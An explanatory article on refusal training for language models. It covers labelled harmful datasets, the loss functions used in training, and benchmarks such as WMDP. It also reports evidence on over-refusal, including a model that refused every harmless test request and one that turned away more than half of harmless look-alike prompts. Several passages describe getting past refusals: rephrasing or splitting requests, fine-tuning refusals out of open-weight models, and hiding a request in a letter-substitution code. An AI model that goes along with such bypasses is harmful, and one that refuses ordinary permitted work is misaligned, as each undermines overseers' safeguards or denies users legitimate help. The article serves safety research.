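# Training language models to refuse with labelled harmful examples, and what happens to their dangerous capabilities

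## Refusing a request and being unable to fulfil it

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Developers collect requests that nobody should get help with, such as how to build a weapon or break into a computer network. They label these requests as harmful, pair each one with a refusal, and train the model on the pairs. If the training works, the model refuses those requests and others like them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) called refusal training the primary safeguard against malicious use.

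Refusal training comes late in a model's development. Developers first pretrain the model by running a very large collection of text through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that its predictions improve. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used about 410 million web documents for the main part of pretraining the small research models in *Deep Ignorance*. A model has to learn much of what a text is about to predict it well, so it learns chemistry, programming and virology along with grammar. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been trained to refuse anything. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them.

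By the time refusal training begins, the model has already been trained on whatever dangerous material the pretraining text contained. A model that refuses a request may therefore still be able to fulfil it, which matters because refusals sometimes fail. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, techniques known as jailbreaks. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and modify, a user can also train the refusals away, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, cites an argument by Jain and colleagues that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" over abilities that remain in place.

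### Two factors

Researchers distinguish between a model's capabilities and its propensities, or informally what it "can do" and what it "tends to do" (*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, 2026). A dangerous capability is knowledge or skill that would help someone cause serious harm, whether or not the model normally shows it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, defined propensities as systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours. Refusing harmful requests is a propensity, usually measured by the compliance rate, the share of requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Recognising harm is separate from refusing, since a model could in principle recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway.

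In the statistical model of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, more capability always raises the chance of success at a task, whereas a propensity has an ideal range, with failures both below and above it. Refusal fits that description, since a language model that refuses too little helps with weapons, while one that over-refuses turns away a student with an ordinary chemistry question.

For a harmful request, compliance and capability combine in a simple way:

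P(useful harmful answer) = P(comply) × P(correct, given that it complies)

This is the ordinary rule for the probability that two things both happen. It is exact when a "useful harmful answer" means that the model complied and the answer was correct. Real answers are often only partly correct, in which case researchers may replace the second factor with a quality score and still multiply the two.

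As an invented example, suppose that before refusal training a model complies with 90% of harmful requests and gets 60% of its answers right. The chance of a useful harmful answer is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. If refusal training cuts compliance to 2% and leaves accuracy unchanged, the chance falls to 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012, which is 45 times smaller. If another method removes knowledge instead, so that compliance stays at 90% but only 5% of answers are right, the chance is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. The last column of the table gives the chance for each method if somebody restores the model's original compliance rate.

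| Invented example | P(comply) | P(correct, given that it complies) | Chance of a useful harmful answer | Same, with compliance back at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Refusal training | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.012 | 0.54 |
| Knowledge removed | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.045 |

With these numbers, refusal training gives more protection in everyday use than removing knowledge does, but it gives none once the model complies again. The whole refusal row assumes that fine-tuning changes only the first factor, and only experiments can settle whether that is true.

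Measuring the second factor directly can also mislead researchers. A well-trained model answers very few harmful requests, and those are probably the mild or ambiguous ones, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how it would do on the requests it refused. To find out what the model knows about the requests it refuses, researchers need either a version that does not refuse or questions that do not trigger refusals.

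### One document and one request

Labelled harmful text has three main uses as a safeguard, and they act on different factors. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) broadly distinguishes between keeping harmful knowledge out of a model and training the model to resist misuse even when it has that knowledge. Suppose, for example, that a review article explains how to alter a virus in enough detail to help someone with bad intentions, and a user later asks a model for the method.

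Data filtering reduces a model's ability to fulfil a dangerous request without changing its willingness to try. Before pretraining, software scans the text collection and removes documents it labels as dangerous, and the model trains on the rest. If a user later asks for a method described in a removed document, the model has no particular tendency to refuse. It will probably try to answer and get the method wrong, unless it learned the same facts from another document or the user pastes the removed one into the prompt.

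Refusal training leaves an article describing a harmful method in the pretraining text, so the model can still learn the method from it. The developer labels a request for the method as harmful, writes a refusal, and fine-tunes the model until the refusal becomes the more likely reply. The training examples do not contain the method, and the model is not rewarded for forgetting it. Refusal training should therefore make the model much less likely to try to answer but have little effect on its ability to answer correctly, although fine-tuning changes the model's weights and could have side effects.

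The remaining option is unlearning, which also starts with a model that has been trained on the article. The developer puts the article in a "forget set" and trains the model to lose its contents, while using a "retain set" of ordinary text to preserve the model's other abilities. For biology, Li and colleagues built their forget set from the scientific papers behind their test questions and used Wikipedia text as the retain set. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, uses the same kinds of sets. If unlearning succeeds, the model may still try to comply with the user's request, but it can no longer provide the method.

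In filtering and unlearning, a document is labelled harmful if it contains dangerous knowledge. In refusal training, a request is labelled harmful because of the answer it asks for, so a one-line question about a nerve agent can be harmful even if it contains no dangerous knowledge itself. Li and colleagues pointed out a weakness in each approach: attackers can get around refusals, later fine-tuning can restore filtered information, and unlearning can remove knowledge that defenders need, especially in cybersecurity.

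### Measuring compliance

To measure the first factor, researchers send a model a list of harmful requests and count how many it answers. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) did this for four leading models of 2024 in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They started with about 400 multiple-choice questions from the chemistry part of the WMDP test, described below, and had GPT-4o rewrite them as open-ended requests that a malicious user might send. They kept the 39 requests that Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged unsafe. StrongREJECT, an automated grader, then scored the models' replies.

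For the second factor, the same models were given the original multiple-choice questions. These sound like exam questions, and the models almost never refused them, so the scores show some of what the models know despite their refusals. The scores are a lower bound, since better prompting might bring out more knowledge.

GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10–15%. On the knowledge questions, o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. By this test, o1 and GPT-4o, both made by OpenAI, knew about the same amount of chemistry, but GPT-4o complied at least three times as often. The compliance rate alone would not have shown that o1 had more of the relevant knowledge than Gemini, which refused about as reliably. There were only 39 requests, so a single changed answer moves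 the compliance rate by more than two and a half percentage points. Bowen and colleagues offered the figures as an illustration and warned against reading them as definitive.

They argued that the right precautions depend on both how reliably a model refuses and how much dangerous knowledge it has. A model with dangerous knowledge and strong refusals may be safe behind a company's own interface, but the company then has to guard the weights against theft and be careful about letting customers fine-tune the model. A model that refuses poorly but has no dangerous knowledge may be safe to release today, though its weak refusals suggest that the company's next, more capable model will also refuse poorly if it is trained in the same way.

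### Measuring knowledge

The most common measure of the second factor is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published in 2024. Unlearning researchers were still reporting scores on it in November 2026. It has 3,668 questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Specialists wrote them after working out how someone might carry out an attack in each field and what that person would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

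The test is called a "proxy" because publishing questions about real weapons knowledge would spread that knowledge. Its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material, and the writers removed anything they judged too sensitive to publish. Since the test might then miss what matters most, Li and colleagues kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions as a private set. The two models they tried scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the proxy tracks more hazardous knowledge, though that knowledge was measured only with more questions from the same project.

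In the standard version of the test, software records the model's answer as whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most probable, so the model has no opportunity to refuse. This suits a test of knowledge well because, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues warn, evaluations easily confuse what a model can do with what its refusal mechanisms let through.

A WMDP score still differs from the second factor, because guessing alone gives 25%. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 70% therefore corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers, the figure in the invented example above. Few models guess blindly, though, and a model that can rule out one or two options will score higher than this formula predicts.

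The test also does not measure whether a model can carry out a task. Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help, but they caution that a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine its facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. The questions do not cover multi-step planning, tool use, or interpreting laboratory images, and they do not measure whether a model would give a real user timely and useful help. Many of the biology questions also came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so some correct answers may reflect memorised sentences.

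The multiple-choice format causes a further problem, because many questions can be answered correctly without any knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. When they gave three language models the answer options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three picked the right option on 405 of the 1,273 questions.

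O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. One drops those 405 questions and keeps the other 868. Their own model, trained on unfiltered text, scored 53% on the full biology part, 73% on the guessable questions and 43% on the stricter set. Its score above the 25% floor was about a third lower on the stricter set than on the full part. In the other version, which has 1,076 questions, the researchers show the model only the question, without the options. They compute the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjust for length, and count the most probable answer as its choice. The model can't compare the options with one another, so test-taking tricks help it much less.

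## Turning labelled harmful requests into training

Each record in a refusal training dataset pairs a request with one or more answers, and labels mark whether an answer is harmful, what kind of harm it could cause and how severe that harm would be. Some training methods use only the request and a refusal. Others also need a harmful answer to train against, so a person or another model has to write one.

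### What a record contains

PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from Peking University, has all of these fields. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, collected 44,600 requests and about 265,000 pairs of a request and an answer, and labelled every pair as safe or unsafe. In one record, a user whose company faces a government lawsuit asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. The record has two answers:

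| Field | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Suggests ways to disguise the payment | Warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer |
| Safety label | Unsafe | Safe |
| Harm categories | Privacy violation, economic crime, white-collar crime | None |
| Severity | Moderate | None |
| Judged more helpful | No | Yes |
| Judged safer | No | Yes |

The safety label describes the answer in context, so a harmless reply to a dangerous request counts as safe. A safe answer must pose no risk in any of 19 harm categories, which include insults, copyright infringement, cybercrime, human trafficking and threats to public health.

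Unsafe answers also get one of three severity levels. Minor harm is legal and slight enough for people to deal with themselves. Moderate harm may break the law or kill individuals, and it requires professionals or the government to step in. Severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to handle. Within cybercrime, for example, an online prank is minor, hacking a small business's servers is moderate, and attacking national infrastructure is severe. Almost three quarters of the unsafe answers are moderate and 14% are severe. Help with causing a pandemic would count as severe.

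Labellers judge helpfulness and safety separately because the two can conflict. In another record, a user asks how to break into a government database. Both answers describe methods, and labellers marked both as unsafe, at the highest severity level. They judged the first answer more helpful and the second safer. Training a model to imitate the "safer" answer would still teach it to give a harmful one. The safe and unsafe labels help prevent this. Ji and colleagues used them to train a "cost model", which scores answers for harmfulness and counts any score above zero as harmful.

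### Where the requests come from

Models wrote 77.6% of the requests in PKU-SafeRLHF. Ji and colleagues first wrote many examples by hand and kept 30 for each harm category, spread over the severity levels. They gave a language model some of these examples, the definitions of the severity levels and a list of rules for AI assistants, and asked it for three new requests of increasing severity that would break the rules. A model then added a reason for the user to ask. For example, it added a complaint about the cost of treating industrial waste to a question about dumping it secretly. Small Llama models, fine-tuned to follow ordinary instructions, wrote the answers.

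A model that reliably refuses is of little use for writing harmful examples. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) generated the bad answers they needed with a "helpful-only" model, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions without any safety data.

Developers also get requests from people. Anthropic hires crowd workers through data platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack its models, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists users, human trainers and researchers among the sources of the model's training data, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists user data and human preferences. These descriptions cover training in general and give no breakdown for harmful requests.

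User requests show what people really ask, but they arrive without labels. Software can do much of the sorting. Mu and colleagues used an automatic moderation model to help select and label 6,700 conversations. They deliberately included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a request to classify hateful text.

### Disagreement among labellers

Twenty-eight full-time labellers worked on PKU-SafeRLHF. For each answer, they saw GPT-4's proposed label and explanation before choosing a label themselves. GPT-4 then checked a sample of the labels, and human inspectors and researchers made further checks. Batches with too many errors went back for relabelling.

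Ji and colleagues compared the judgements of GPT-4, the labellers, the inspectors, the project manager and the researchers. Any two of them agreed 82% to 88% of the time, so they disagreed on roughly one judgement in seven. The labellers agreed with the researchers 83.8% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4 did (86.2%). The labellers and GPT-4 had the lowest agreement of any pair (82.3%), even though the labellers could read GPT-4's judgement first.

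Some of the disagreement arises because the categories overlap. Labels for economic crime and white-collar crime, for example, have a correlation of 0.55. Labellers also bring their own assumptions. When Mu and colleagues had people rank answers to requests about self-harm, some preferred answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues warned that human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete.

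The PKU-SafeRLHF instructions told labellers to set aside questions that required expert knowledge of fields such as coding, finance or physics. A labeller with no training in virology can see that a request mentions a dangerous virus but can't tell whether the answer would work. A general safety dataset may therefore have many obviously criminal requests and few of the technical requests that matter most for weapons.

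Other requests are hard to label because either a professional or an attacker could have sent them. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, call these requests "dual-use". They gave OpenAI's o3 model two versions of a question about the circuit for igniting a fireworks material remotely. o3 fully answered the version that read like a technical exercise but refused the blunter one, although both asked for the same information. Yes-or-no labels on requests encourage this kind of failure because they depend on a guess about the user's intentions.

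### What labellers are exposed to

Labellers have to read harmful answers in full. The PKU-SafeRLHF labellers worked eight hours a day, five days a week, on a dataset whose categories include violence, animal cruelty, human trafficking and sexual abuse. Ji and colleagues reported that the labellers earned about $8 to $9 an hour, more than twice the local minimum wage, and that an ethics board had approved the work. They did not measure how the material affected the labellers. Anthropic says its contracts with data platforms include wellness standards for crowd workers. Developers can also reduce people's exposure by having models do more of the labelling, as in several methods below.

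### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest training method uses a harmful request and a refusal. Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and they assign a probability to every possible next token. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of the refusal more probable. The quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

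L = −Σ log p(refusal token | request, earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the refusal and "log" is the natural logarithm. The loss would be zero if the model were certain of every token, and it grows as the probabilities fall.

Suppose a refusal has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95. The loss is 2.996 + 0.511 + 0.105 + 0.051 = 3.663. Most of it comes from the first token, because a model that has started to refuse will usually continue. If training raises the first probability to 0.90 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss falls to 0.773. The probability of the whole refusal, which is the product of the four probabilities, rises from under 3% to 46%.

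The harmful answer does not appear in this formula. It becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, so a likelier refusal leaves less probability for other answers. The loss also does not depend on whether the model retains the facts that the harmful answer would have used. The model can also refuse requests that were not in the training data, because it uses the same weights for every request, and a change that makes it refuse many harmful requests tends to affect how it responds to similar ones.

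### Training on pairs of answers

Preference optimisation uses the harmful answer as well. It builds on a standard formula for comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, which Ji and colleagues also used. If each answer y to a request x has a score R(y, x), the probability that a person prefers answer y_w to answer y_l is

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(R(y_w, x) − R(y_l, x))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. In the traditional approach, developers fit a separate "reward model" to people's choices and then train the language model to write answers that score well.

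Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It compares the language model with a frozen copy of itself from before this stage of training, and takes as an answer's score how much likelier the answer has become. The loss is

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))])

For refusal training, y_w is the refusal and y_l is the harmful answer. The model gives the whole answer y with probability π(y|x), and the frozen copy gives it with probability π_ref(y|x). The constant β controls how far the model moves from the copy. With a smaller β, the model must move farther to lower the loss by the same amount.

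A model with only four possible replies to a harmful request can illustrate one step of DPO. The replies are a refusal, a harmful answer, a paraphrase of the harmful answer with the same instructions, and an unrelated reply. The training pair is the refusal and the first harmful answer. Before the step, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693.

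The model gets its four probabilities from four raw scores, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The training software calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each score. At the start, with β = 0.1, the slope is −β/2 = −0.05 for the refusal, +β/2 = +0.05 for the harmful answer and zero for the other two replies. The software then moves each score in the opposite direction to its slope, by the slope times a step size. A step size of 20, which is unrealistically large but makes the effect visible, raises the refusal's score by 1 and lowers the harmful answer's score by 1.

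| Reply | Before | After one step | After more steps (scores moved by 3 in total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.100 | 0.296 | 0.794 |
| Harmful answer in the training pair | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0.008 |
| Paraphrase of the harmful answer | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.158 |
| Unrelated reply | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.040 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.598 | 0.437 |

The first step cuts the probability of the harmful answer by more than half, but it makes the paraphrase slightly more likely because some of the lost probability goes to the paraphrase. Later steps make the paraphrase less likely too, but only because the refusal takes probability from it. In the last column, the paraphrase is 20 times as likely as the original harmful answer, although it would be just as useful to an attacker.

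Real models use the same weights to produce a harmful answer and its paraphrase, so training against one usually makes the other somewhat less likely. Experiments are needed to measure how much, because no dataset could include every paraphrase. An answer with 30 places where either of two wordings would work has more than a billion versions. Circuit breaking tries to avoid depending on particular wordings by scrambling a model's internal states on harmful text.

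Shared weights can also make the refusal itself less likely, because the DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two answers. Suppose that training lowers the probability of the refusal from 0.10 to 0.037 and that of the harmful answer from 0.40 to 0.020. The refusal has gained as much relative to the harmful answer as in the first step above, so the loss is again 0.598. But 94% of the probability is now on replies that don't affect the loss, including the paraphrase.

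Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, noted that many preference losses penalise only this margin. They instead set a minimum probability of refusal for every harmful request and a maximum for every harmless one. Within those limits, training keeps the model close to a helpful model without safeguards. Because each request has its own limit, a good average can't hide a few harmful requests that the model still answers. In tests on small language models, this reduced the worst violations and largely preserved performance.

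### Rewards for following written rules

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the model switches from one harmful answer to a paraphrase, the paraphrase also gets a low score, provided the grader recognises it as harmful. Harmful answers that the model rarely writes during training rarely get a score, so the model may still give some of them afterwards.

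The grader may be a reward model trained on people's comparisons. This set-up, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, depends heavily on which comparisons people supply. The first time Mu and colleagues trained a model on human safety labels, it refused every harmless request in their test set. The labellers had supplied too few examples of refusals that deserved a low rating, so the reward model had not learned that refusing a harmless request is a mistake. Ji and colleagues found that it helps to label helpfulness and safety separately. One of their models trained this way beat its original version in 94.0% of comparisons for harmlessness, compared with 88.6% when trained with a single combined label.

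Mu and colleagues then replaced most of the human labels with written rules. They broke OpenAI's instructions for labellers down into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses", "is judgmental" or "complies with the request". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer, and the total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + Σ w_i φ_i

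Here R_helpful comes from a reward model that scores only helpfulness, φ_i is mostly the probability that statement i is true, and w_i is that statement's weight. To set the weights, the researchers had the helpful-only model write four answers to each request, including an ideal one and an unacceptable one. The written rules rank these answers, and a quick calculation finds weights that make better answers score at least 1 higher than worse ones.

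For example, suppose the helpfulness model scores any refusal 0.2 and a harmful answer 1.0. If the weights are +1.5 for refusing, −1.5 for complying and −0.5 for being judgmental, a polite refusal scores 1.7, a judgmental refusal 1.2 and the harmful answer −0.5. The three responses are in the right order, but the two refusals are only 0.5 apart, so the calculation would increase the penalty for judgmental language.

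People had to label only 518 answers for this method, to check and improve the language model's judgements. The largest model judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest only 44%.

Mu and colleagues compared the result with a model trained on human safety labels and with one that had no safety training. Members of their team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them:

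| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training on human labels produced the safest model, while training on rules produced one that refused far fewer harmless requests. Mu and colleagues preferred the rule-trained model because their score gives equal weight to safety and to avoiding needless refusals. That weighting may suit everyday topics, but a developer worried about weapons might well choose the model trained on human labels. The judges saw only 70 requests that called for a refusal. On 790 unsafe requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations, an automatic check found no disallowed content in 99.8% of answers from the model trained on human labels, 96.0% from the model trained on rules, and 69.3% from the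 model without safety training.

All three models scored similarly on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they scored between 38.5% and 39.8%. So both kinds of safety training changed how often the model refused but had no obvious effect on its knowledge of science, although none of these tests was about weapons.

### Reasoning over a written policy

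In the methods described so far, the developer's policy affects the labels or rewards, but the model is never given the policy itself and has to infer it from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to teach the policy directly to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. For each request in a labelled collection, it gives the model the request and the part of its policy that covers the request's category. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. Another model, which also has access to the policy, filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy text from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on them, using the supervised loss given above but applying it to the reasoning as well as the answer. Since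 the policy is no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn to recall it. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the policy scores the answers.

People still write the policy, but they do not have to write or label any answers. *STAR-1* (2025), an open version of the same idea, uses a policy for each of eight harm categories, based partly on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. A reasoning model wrote the chains of thought and the answers for 41,000 combinations of a request, a category and a policy.

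In an example from OpenAI, a user disguises a request with a simple letter-substitution code and tells the model to answer without revealing the decoded text. The o1 model decodes the message in its chain of thought, finds a request for help hiding payments from the police, goes through the relevant policy and refuses. A model that has learned only to associate certain words with refusals could easily miss such a request, because the code hides those words.

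OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing jailbreak prompts and at answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. In the chemistry test by Bowen and colleagues, o1 also complied far less often than GPT-4o. The models differ in other ways too, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the training method.

### Safe-completions

Deliberative alignment, as OpenAI first used it, still taught the model to choose between complying and refusing. In August 2025, Yuan and colleagues described its successor, safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. This method trains the model based on the content of its answer instead of the apparent intention behind the request.

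OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse requests for advice on wrongdoing and requests that closely resembled them. Under the new one, an answer is unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier, for example by giving detailed steps or solving a technical problem. The model may give a general overview of well-known car theft methods, but it should refuse even general information if the user says outright that they want to hurt someone.

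During fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a partial answer that stays at a safe level of detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, graders give each answer a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

In an invented example, a model is asked a dual-use question about a virus. A complete laboratory procedure might score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A one-line refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of the general biology that leaves out the procedure might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety. Its reward of 0.6 is the highest of the three, so training favours the explanation. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a safer alternative,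 so a good refusal can earn a high reward when no part of the request is safe to answer.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They gave both versions about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users and had another model grade the answers. The safe-completion version was safer than the other on dual-use requests and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious requests also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with any added advice a higher one.

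People who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached a similar conclusion on 2,000 requests related to illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%.

The evidence on biology is mixed. On 620 requests related to biological risks, the two matched models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was more helpful. GPT-5 was safer than o3, which OpenAI had trained with refusals. Among the answers that graders marked as unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 is a different and more capable model, and the matched comparison suggests that safe-completions may not explain why it was safer.

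The compliance rate counts each response as either an answer or a refusal, which makes partial answers hard to score. To evaluate safe-completions, researchers have to measure how much dangerous detail an answer contains. A model that describes a procedure only in general terms may still have learned the details.

### What the leading laboratories report in 2026

OpenAI continues to use safe-completions and written policies. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) measures how the model handles harmful requests mainly by the "safe completion rate", the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow. OpenAI also says that reasoning lets its models follow its policies.

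For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added more adversarial training, in which developers create attacks on a model and train it to resist them. Other models generate many of the attacks. To test whether this resistance extends to new attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests from an attacker model that had not contributed to the training data. Astra had high refusal rates on these tests. OpenAI also trained Astra with an adjustable boundary between answering and refusing, so the model can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

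Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists instruction examples, reinforcement learning data and human preferences among its training materials. Researchers at Google DeepMind investigated which training stage matters most for safety in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. They applied only Google's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the finished models. Both sets of models gave unsafe answers and refused harmless requests at very similar rates, so the later stages seem to have added little. The researchers did not expect this result and cautioned against applying it to other companies' models. One reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak.

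Anthropic says it trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document that describes the values the company wants the model to have. It also keeps a helpful-only version for testing. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers that block risky exchanges about biology and cybersecurity, and gives vetted organisations access to Mythos with fewer restrictions. It judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. For such requests, Anthropic relies on both the classifiers and the model's own refusals.

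## How much labelled data is needed, and what it does to harmless requests

A few hundred labelled examples can teach a small model to refuse most openly harmful requests. With more examples, the model may start refusing harmless requests that sound harmful. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) measured both effects when many public models followed instructions but had little or no refusal training.

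### A few hundred examples

Bianchi and colleagues took 2,000 questions from a public Anthropic collection of attempts to get harmful answers out of a model. GPT-3.5 wrote safe replies, most of them refusals, and the researchers reviewed them. GPT-3.5 also turned the questions into instructions, so "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. The researchers then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and fine-tuned three base models on the mixture: LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B. (The number is the count of weights in billions.)

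LLaMA 7B trained without any safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding as few as 100 safety examples made its answers less harmful, according to scores from a separate model trained to rate harmfulness. Adding 500 to 1,000, or 2% to 5% of the training data, made them much less harmful. Results were similar for the other two models tested.

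General ability hardly changed. With 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B's score went from 77.16 to 77.09 on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, and from 79.65 to 79.33 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Mu and colleagues later found the same on their own general tests. None of these tests covered dangerous knowledge.

The model trained with 2,000 safety examples refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, a collection of requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill weeds or where to shoot a photo. Since 500 to 1,000 examples had already made the model much safer, adding more improved safety little and caused a good deal of over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few harmless requests of this kind.

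Models trained on the original questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same questions rewritten as instructions. A half-and-half mixture worked about as well as instructions alone. Even the model trained without safety examples usually rejected a hateful claim when asked whether it agreed, but it would write an argument for the same claim when told to.

All of these tests used direct requests, and the researchers expected skilled attackers to find jailbreaks. A few hundred examples is therefore an estimate of how many it takes to get a small model to start refusing. A developer whose model has to withstand determined attackers will need more.

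### Why so few are enough

Fine-tuning probably does not have to teach a model what harm is. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested this by fine-tuning base models on responses without the requests. The training data combined 1,000 ordinary responses with 100, 200 or 500 refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. The models still refused many harmful requests, at rates approaching those of models trained on complete request-response pairs, although they needed more refusals in training to get there. They were also not much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

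The models must have learned during pretraining which requests these refusals would fit. They had some help because the refusals included reasons, and a reply that calls burglary illegal shows what the request was about. If recognising harm does come from pretraining, a model pretrained on filtered text might not learn to refuse as easily.

Some base models refuse harmful requests before any fine-tuning. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48% of them on average, and the corresponding chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot". They warned against reading much into the exact rates, because small changes to a prompt can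 greatly alter how a base model continues it.

One explanation is that the pretraining data contained transcripts of ChatGPT refusing requests. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 both came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and many of their refusals read like a chatbot's. LLaMA 1, whose web data is older, gave short, blunt refusals, unlike the long, moralising ones of its chat version.

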